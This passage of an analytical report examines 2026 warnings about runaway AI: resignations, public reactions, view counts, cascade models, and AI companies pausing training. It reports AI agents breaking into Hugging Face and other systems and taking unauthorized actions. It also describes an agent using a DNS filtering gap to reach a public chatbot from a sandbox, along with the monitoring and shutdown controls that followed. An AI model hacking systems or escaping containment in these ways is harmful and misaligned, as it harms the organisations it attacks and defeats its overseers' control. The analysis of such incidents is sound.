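Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon's account of the company was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, described the fear as common among her peers.

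These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about people's beliefs, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that nobody can derive from a measurement.

*Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called the extinction claim preposterous and suggested that Coxon had spent too long among believers. *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) made a more precise objection. Benthall treats risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E is what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. The warners count every human life as exposed but identify the hazard only as "AI", a term he considers far too imprecise for a discussion of extinction. He thinks more mundane harms are much more likely. If nobody can specify H, multiplying it by a huge E doesn't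 produce a usable estimate, whether alarming or reassuring.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never answered the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do. Coxon did suggest that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, but that is for companies and governments to act on. Forlini is right that it gave most readers nothing to do.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. His tone had been less alarmed in a January essay, where he rejected "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. He also warned that the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023 and that "the technology itself doesn’t care about what is fashionable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

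In September he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

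Unlike most of the other warnings, that forecast has a date. But Amodei wrote that a swarm *could* be capable of this, so the forecast could still be right even if no swarm has done it by September 2027. Controlled tests of what such a swarm can do would be better evidence.

His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators, such as METR, would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

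Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. paddo concluded that the two men agreed about the danger but not about who should be in charge. Coxon did not want a private company to make such decisions, and Amodei's company was still setting its own pace.

### How far each warning spread

In a Fortune article, Lichtenberg compared the reach of Coxon's warning with that of earlier ones. Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article. Other counts support the general picture but show that some of the comparisons were unfair.

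| Post on X | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | 6.1 million | date not given |
| Sharma's letter, February 2026 | about 1 million | same day |
| Shumer's essay, February 2026 | more than 80 million, reportedly | date not given |
| Coxon's first post, September 2026 | 169 million | five days later |
| Coxon's post on what AI staff believe | 24.1 million | within two days |
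| Hubinger's reply to that post | 40.2 million | within two days |

The counts for Hubinger's reply and the post it answered are the most reliable, because Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the posts with X's own figures. The 169 million figure comes from paddo and is consistent with Forlini's figure of more than 150 million three days earlier.

Sharma's view count is the most misleading. Lichtenberg gives it as the total after 48 hours, but Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* traces it to Forbes, which had counted about a million views by the afternoon of the day he posted. Comparing a few hours of views for Sharma with several days of views for Coxon exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large, since Coxon's posts had passed 100 million views after a single night.

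The posts probably reached fewer people than the more than 100 million Fortune reported, because X can count multiple views from the same user. Views on X are also a poor measure of the reach of warnings that spread by other routes, such as Hinton's newspaper interview or a letter with its own website.

### Why Coxon and not the others?

Leike's post is less similar to Coxon's than Lichtenberg suggests in calling them nearly identical. Leike accused one company of neglecting safety. Sharma wrote about peril in general and about living by one's values. Coxon said in a few plain sentences that AI might kill everyone within about four years and that his colleagues thought so too. Blunt claims are easier to repeat, which may explain some of the difference in reach.

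There was also more evidence by the time Coxon resigned in September. When Leike resigned, no company had reported hundreds of its agents attacking another firm. By September, three companies had disclosed break-ins of some kind, and Anthropic had shown that its models could find serious software flaws. The summer's events probably explain why so many insiders were ready to agree with Coxon, and Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as a reason he changed his mind.

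Evidence alone doesn't explain the number of views. Coxon revealed no new incident or test result. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure and had far more senior people behind it, yet Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that drew less attention. If the public had mainly been weighing evidence and expertise, the letter should have drawn at least as much. But it was a careful request for tools that might be needed one day, which is much less gripping than a resignation.

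paddo attributes the reach to the replies. Earlier resignations had met with silence from colleagues, while Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public within an hour and a half. By 10 September his reply had many more views than the post it answered, so it clearly reached a large audience of its own. But Coxon's first post had more views than both together, and nobody has worked out how many people would have seen it without Hubinger.

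According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they already held privately once they see others doing so. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. The 267 anonymous signatures in July also suggest that some employees were reluctant to speak under their own names, though they may have feared their employers more than public ridicule.

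#### An audience angry about data centers

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI models, use a great deal of electricity. Polling and tracking by Gallup, Heatmap and Echelon Insights all showed opinion on data centers shifting in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think building data centers rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of the year.

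Someone who already distrusts AI companies may be quicker to believe an employee who calls them reckless. A slow change in public opinion could therefore help explain the difference between how warnings were received in 2024 and in September 2026. It can't explain why Shumer's essay drew many times more views than Sharma's warning in February, because both addressed the same public in the same week.

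No one has shown that the people who shared Coxon's posts also opposed data centers. People can object to higher electricity bills without thinking about extinction. If resentment of data centers drove the response, the posts should have spread most in places with bitter local disputes over them. Researchers could check this with data on where people shared the posts.

The backlash may matter more for how politicians respond to a warning. Within about two days of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, had promised a bill to pause AI development. According to Lichtenberg, no earlier warning had brought such a quick response from both sides. But paddo notes that Sanders had started drafting his bill before Coxon resigned.

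#### An availability cascade

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how an availability cascade works. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When one person voices a fear, others find it more plausible because they have heard it. Some of them repeat it, which makes it more plausible to the next people who hear it. The original claim can be true or false, as Lichtenberg emphasizes, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

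In a related model, the information cascade, a crowd's agreement may be weak evidence even when everyone in it is sensible. Suppose people speak in turn about whether a warning is sound. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and each has heard everyone who spoke before. If the first two people follow their own hunches and endorse the warning, a third who privately doubts it has two hunches in favour and one against. That person can reasonably endorse it too, and everyone afterwards is in the same position.

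The chance that the first two hunches are both favourable is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% if the warning is sound, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if it isn't. A million unanimous endorsements therefore favour the warning by only 36 to 16, or 2.25 to 1, which is no more evidence than the first two people provided.

This describes strangers sharing a post better than it describes Coxon's colleagues. Turner's job had been to work out how to prevent the catastrophe, so he had information of his own and wasn't just copying Hubinger. But their opinions aren't fully independent. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes AI safety as a very small world, and people in a small world tend to read the same arguments and persuade one another. A dozen endorsements from inside it are stronger evidence than a dozen shares by strangers, but weaker than agreement among a dozen experts who had never met.

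A cascade would also explain why similar warnings had such different fates, since small accidents can determine which message gets the early attention it needs. Coxon got early attention from the Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and from three accounts that cover AI policy, which shared the thread within 15 minutes. Some sceptics found this suspicious, but paddo replies that people who leave with a message often arrange press coverage in advance, and that Coxon's colleagues would have had the same things to confirm either way.

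The cascade explanation can fit almost any result. If Sharma's letter had spread widely instead, the same theory would have explained that too. It is still a plausible explanation for the size of Coxon's audience, but the summer's incidents better explain why people inside the companies backed him. That backing is the clearest difference between his resignation and the earlier ones.

### Are the warnings marketing?

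Many critics suspect the companies of warning about AI because it helps their business. One charge is that the warnings serve as advertising, since a product that could end humanity must be very capable. Another is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Both charges became more pointed in September because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Benthall observed of the industry. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement.

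Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, executives toned it down for the press. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo doubted they would give up their shares when the share sale brought in billions. Promising to give up money is easy, but Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, according to paddo.

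The advertising charge also fits some statements much better than others. A chief executive who says his company's product is powerful and needs careful handling may well impress investors. It is harder to see what Anthropic gained when the head of its alignment research wrote, in a post with 40 million views, that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Karpf's argument is better because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he isn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf's main complaint is that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

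Karpf's best example is the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors only because governments require them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI industry's backers paid them salaries to match Anthropic's, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. If they earned a fifth as much for the same work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

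Amodei has answered part of this. He wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators too, and in November he published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf would reply that Amodei is still helping to write the rules for his own industry, and would rather see existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold the companies liable for harm their products cause. The merits of these proposals don't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because he could sincerely propose a rule that mainly helps Anthropic, and a rule that Anthropic likes could still make everyone safer.

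In September Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, considered whether candour about the danger makes people more anxious. Forlini thought that posts like Coxon's left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is one reporter's impression, and view counts can't confirm it, because people look at a post for many reasons, including to mock it. Reassuring the public is also risky for the companies, because any calm might last only until another employee resigns and describes what executives said in private.

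## Whether the warnings slowed anything

As far as anyone knows, no major AI company observed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023. Leading companies did not disclose that they had paused any training until more than three years later. By then, their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and the US government had taken two models offline.

| Who and when | Length | What stopped | What set it off |
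|---|---|---|---|
| US government, from 12 June 2026 | 19 days | Access to Anthropic's two top models | An order aimed at those models |
| OpenAI, from late July 2026 | Two weeks, longer for some work | Some training and research use | The Hugging Face break-in; later, evidence about a new model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Higher-risk training and some hacking tests | Break-ins by its own models |
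| OpenAI, from 20 September 2026 | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that reached the internet |

### Pauses inside the companies

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did so straight after the Hugging Face break-in, according to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out.

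OpenAI cited the break-in as one reason for delaying Astra, a then-unreleased model. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not cite public alarm. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of what it could do to computer systems. OpenAI still planned to release Astra eventually, and customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

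Some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. One was Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked companies to slow down next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". But the letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it can't explain why the company stopped its riskiest jobs right after the incident. It may have encouraged OpenAI to stop more work, or to talk about it. Older warnings may also have mattered, since OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it had a model that might reach it.

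Anthropic's pause shows how little outsiders can see. On 19 August Axios reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it had stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents, and had resumed most of it by the time of the announcement. The pause had therefore probably begun before Anthropic gave its reassurance. The company also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

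OpenAI's second pause came a month after it announced its new controls. On 20 September an agent was practising web searches on an offline copy of the web when it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August rules, staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm; otherwise, they were supposed to pause the activity.

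OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, took the escape as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. Kahn seems right about containment. But a few questions to a chatbot led to a broader halt than an attack on another company had, though they were much less serious, which suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop.

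OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current controls. The company now trains frontier models without internet access, and staff can use a central "Control Room" to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it.

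In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that the security changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Companies have a commercial reason to emphasize what they give up for safety, but two leading companies did interrupt work they wanted to do.

### Agreement to slow down, in principle

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei had proposed the slowdown that day, and Altman and Musk were among those who agreed. The endorsements did not stop anything themselves, but they came only days after Coxon's resignation, so general alarm probably contributed more to them than to the pauses.

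After the warnings, OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. OpenAI also postponed going public until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

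Gizmodo complained that companies could appear to champion safety by calling for coordination while taking little initiative themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls. Firstpost reported that the third version of the policy dropped this requirement. A company is less constrained by a rule it can rewrite than by one set by somebody else.

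OpenAI has since proposed shared rules that would require every lab to prove its safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. It says its own pause hurt it competitively. But the proposal doesn't yet specify the first level or how a lab would prove its safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The companies are most likely to fight over those two details.

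### Governments and courts

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a binding law that would have made developers of frontier models liable for some harms. A coalition of academics and start-ups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that regulation had to be workable and based on evidence. In Techdirt's hostile account, exaggerated fear produced a bad bill and then a backlash. If that is right, alarm can weaken the case for slowing AI development as well as strengthen it.

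Milder laws followed, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws make danger easier to see but don't restrict what a company can build. He now wants the US government to have the power to block a dangerous model, just as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

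The government soon showed that it already had a power of this kind. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to gonioai's *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and that access returned on 1 July.

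This order is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can stop a frontier model. But it only stopped people from using two finished models, and Anthropic was still free to train new ones. It is also weak evidence that warnings about runaway AI worked, because export controls exist to keep technology away from rivals and enemies. A government can want to control who uses a model and still want its companies to build better ones as fast as possible.

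Veiga reported that on 13 September, the day after the labs endorsed a slower pace, President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the opposite position in a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. The proposal is a clear political response to fear of runaway AI, but so far it binds nobody. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before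 a British AI law.

Two lawsuits from November could have more immediate effects. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Using these warnings as evidence may make executives more careful about what they admit.

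California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, concerns the Hugging Face attack, which the state alleges was foreseeable because of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court can rule on that allegation without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. Both suits were only weeks old in early December.

### Data centers and electricity bills

Local opponents may have obstructed more AI construction than any national politician. They blocked or delayed $130 billion of data-center projects in early 2026, but that total probably exaggerates the effect on AI. A delayed project may still open, and a company that loses one site can often build at another. Data centers also have many uses besides training frontier models. To estimate the slowdown, researchers would need to know how much computing power AI companies lost and for how long.

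Complaints about electricity bills should also not be counted as a response to warnings about runaway AI. Amodei sees the hostility to data centers mainly as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI, and thinks companies should absorb any increase in rates, as Anthropic has pledged to do. If companies kept such promises and local opposition continued, his explanation would seem more plausible than the one about bills, but neither involves loss of control.

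### A race between two countries

People can agree about a danger and still fail to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines why, using a model of two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. It concludes that an agreed halt can be in a country's own interest if the country fears loss of control enough.

A country that wins safely gets 1 point. In the harshest version of the model, the loser gets nothing, and both countries lose C points if there is a catastrophe. If C is 4, each country considers a catastrophe four times as bad as a safe victory is good. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is zero if it paused and 15% if it raced, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts.

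Suppose that the countries are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82% of the time when uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1 in the model). The country that races alone can therefore expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

points. With C = 1 that comes to 0.82 × 0.70, or about 0.57. The same method gives the other results.

| What the two countries do | First country's result if C = 1 | If C = 4 | If C = 10 |
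|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.57 rather than 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 rather than 0.06 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Russell described, and it holds even if both countries understand the danger perfectly.

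At C = 4, a country's best choice depends on what its rival does. If it expects the rival to pause, it should pause too, since 0.50 for pausing beats 0.20 for racing. If it expects the rival to race, it should race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. At C = 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. For equal rivals, the best choice starts to depend on the other country at a C of about 1.6, and pausing becomes better in either case at about 8.9.

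A higher perceived cost can therefore turn a race into a pause without making anybody less selfish, but it can also have no effect. If C rose from 0.5 to 1.5, leaders would be three times as worried but would make the same choice.

The model's assumptions about a pause are very generous, though, because countries that both pause still have an even chance of winning safely. Its "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, and each country valued that at 0, a country with a pausing rival would want to race until C reached about 5.7. Countries would therefore have to be much more afraid to accept a permanent ban than a temporary pause.

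If one country is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time when both make the same choice (a lead of Δ = 0.3), it does best to pause even if the other races. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, because it has a chance to catch up while the leader pauses.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order of that year, which required developers to share the results of safety tests. This evidence is weak, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a signature or a poll answer doesn't show how a head of government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, so readers have a reason to check the paper's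 assumptions, though the affiliation doesn't affect its arithmetic.

The model also leaves out much of politics. Its countries choose only once, whereas real governments face elections and can change course every year. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### China and verification

The objection American politicians take most seriously is that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped. After the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited a plan announced by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

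This is a good argument against an American pause that China does not join. It is weaker against a mutual pause, because Wu's plan shows what a Chinese company does during a race, and American companies' plans look much the same to Beijing. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July 2026 that AI must not evade human control. He may have been sincere or merely diplomatic, and nobody has tested this by making China a concrete offer.

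Each side also has reasons to doubt the other's offers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted the strict limitations in an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause. A Chinese government wondering whether American companies would stop could read those limitations and see how the American president had responded to the idea.

Verification matters most in the middle column of the race table. At C = 4, a country wants to pause if it is confident that its rival has paused, so reliable inspections could be enough to end the race. At C = 1, inspections wouldn't be enough, because a country would still gain 0.07 by racing even if it knew its rival had paused. An agreement would also need a penalty for cheating greater than 0.07.

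The United States and China don't yet have a reliable way to inspect each other's AI laboratories. Even inside the United States, outsiders learned about Anthropic's pause from Anthropic, weeks after it began. Evaluators with offices and laptops inside American companies could improve oversight there and might help develop inspection methods for wider use, but they would provide no information about a Chinese laboratory that refused to admit them.

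### How much the brakes have slowed AI

The restraints that have worked so far are a company's control over its own computers and a government's power to restrict a finished product. Both can take effect quickly, but nobody has yet used either long enough to obviously affect progress.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. METR has estimated that the time horizon of recent models doubles every 131 days. At that rate, if OpenAI had made no progress during the pauses, its models' time horizon would have ended up roughly 12% shorter than without the pauses (2^(−25/131) ≈ 0.88). METR's margin of error for a single model is far larger, so the delay would not be visible in its data. OpenAI continued some research during the first pause, so 12% is too high, but holding back its largest run may have delayed it by more than 25 days.

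The strong no-brakes claim, that nobody can slow AI, is therefore false, but the weaker one, that nobody will slow it for long while rivals continue, has held so far. The company pauses followed specific failures, and each ended once the company was satisfied with its own repairs. No group of competing labs has yet stopped under shared rules, no outside body has ordered a lab to stop training, and no lab has held back for months because of a danger that had not already caused an incident. The hardest test would be a pause that left a company visibly behind a competitor, because its executives and investors would then have to decide how much they would give up to avoid the danger.

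## How the press and the rival camps talk about runaway AI

Most people learned of the letters, resignations and pauses from the news or social media. Researchers have studied large collections of articles, headlines and posts to find out how alarming the coverage was and which dangers it described. The largest collections end in 2024, so they cover the period after ChatGPT's release but none of the events of 2026.

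### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million articles that the New York Times published between 1986 and 2016 and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for optimism about AI and marked which hopes or fears from a fixed list it contained.

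Press coverage of AI declined after 1987, when the technology had fallen short of what was promised. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry that AI was advancing too slowly peaked in 1988, when the industry was in trouble.

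The tripling is based on only 231 mentions in 30 years, and a mention counted if one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs had been picked out wrongly. Requiring two workers to agree removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, but used software trained on the newspaper ratings, so the two results are not fully independent.

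The cause of the 2009 rise is unclear. The rise followed both a revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, and a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists, including Horvitz, discussed the long-term future of AI and its dangers. Because the two came at about the same time, the newspaper data can't separate their effects.

### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

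Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after it. They scored the headlines for "AI anxiety", by which they mean a sense that AI is an alien force acting independently of people. To do this, they statistically combined nine features of the headlines into one index. A headline scored higher if, for example, AI was its grammatical subject, its verb normally described a human action, or it was phrased as a question.

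The number of headlines rose from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the second. The anxiety index rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones. In a separate analysis of emotional tone, negative headlines became more common, though positive ones still outnumbered them.

The regional figure is shaky because some of those papers had published very little about AI before ChatGPT. The Münchner Merkur's AI coverage grew almost 38-fold. The index began to fall in both groups in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, while the number of headlines kept growing, so more coverage didn't mean more anxious headlines.

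The index also counts the idea of AI acting by itself as a misunderstanding. A headline such as "AI agents hack into Hugging Face" would have been accurate in July 2026, but it would probably score high because AI is the subject and hacking is something people do.

Two smaller studies relied more on human readers. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 into themes and found a "complex and at times paradoxical" picture of AI. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined articles published up to May 2023 that mentioned both ChatGPT and education. Fear, vulnerability or existential risk appeared in 17 of 44 articles in Canada's Globe and Mail and 2 of 11 in The Economist. Claims about the chatbot's overwhelming abilities appeared in more of them,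 27 of the 55.

### The dangers that news outlets emphasized

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a much broader sample in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o model against 300 articles that one of them had labelled by hand, then used it to pick out the articles that described effects of AI. The model then summarized every negative effect it found, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

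Harms to society came first among the six categories of risk, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. Talk of extinction did not dominate this sample, which includes all of 2023, when some critics believed it had taken over the media.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. Counting summaries also gives a front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a passing remark. And reporters mostly cover things that have happened, such as the posting of a fake video, so the low rank of possible catastrophes doesn't show that journalists considered them unlikely.

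### Why coverage is a poor measure of belief

News coverage of AI doesn't necessarily reflect public opinion, because editors decide how much to publish and readers may ignore it or disagree with it. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a Latin American index that found digital news outlets 42% optimistic and 13% pessimistic about AI, while social media was 23% optimistic and 31% pessimistic. Social media may not reflect public opinion either, because its users aren't a representative sample of the public.

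Software that scores the tone of a text also has trouble with context. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of an El País headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which is good news even though it mentions disease and poverty.

Irony and reported speech are even harder to handle. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the fiercest critics of the warnings, filled an April 2023 article with quotations about the end of the world to ridicule them. A program that counted frightening words could easily rank it among the articles expressing the most alarm that year.

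Even a count of the word "accelerated" can mislead. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used software to group words that appear in similar contexts, and found that "postpandemic" was one of the words closest to its "acceleration" topic in the news. Some of the news articles may have been about how fast businesses adopted technology after Covid-19, which has little to do with AI improving itself.

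### Four narratives and a choice of speed

Other researchers have classified the arguments instead of scoring their tone. In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors identified four common narratives about AI that generates text and images, which the University of Stuttgart's *New publication* (2024) summarizes:

- Future AI could escape human control, perhaps with catastrophic results.
- AI should advance quickly because its benefits far outweigh its minimal risks.
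- Fakes, environmental damage and other present harms deserve attention ahead of speculative ones.
- Governments should deal with present and existential risks together.

A single scale from optimism to pessimism can't capture the views on this list. People who hold the first view and people who hold the third are both worried, but they often accuse each other of worrying about the wrong thing. Gilardi and his co-authors did not measure how common each narrative was. According to the Hertie School, where one of them works, they warned that narratives may serve commercial or political interests and called for research into the narratives' effects.

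Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three main debates they found was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The others were about how to build AI and whether to regard it as a tool or as something more like a colleague.

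When the interviewees discussed morality, most stressed only the benefits or only the risks. One said he stopped paying attention when he heard words like "catastrophic". Another, who worked on AI policy, joked in 2023 that he had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend".

Anthis and colleagues argue that a warning can backfire as people simplify it. Investors who hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may repeat only the first half. The study's best example is Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. That is one founder's recollection, and the study did not measure whether warnings generally speed up development. But people who issue warnings have to consider this real possibility, since those most excited to hear that AI will be enormously powerful may be the ones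 who want to own it.

### Race, brakes and runaway

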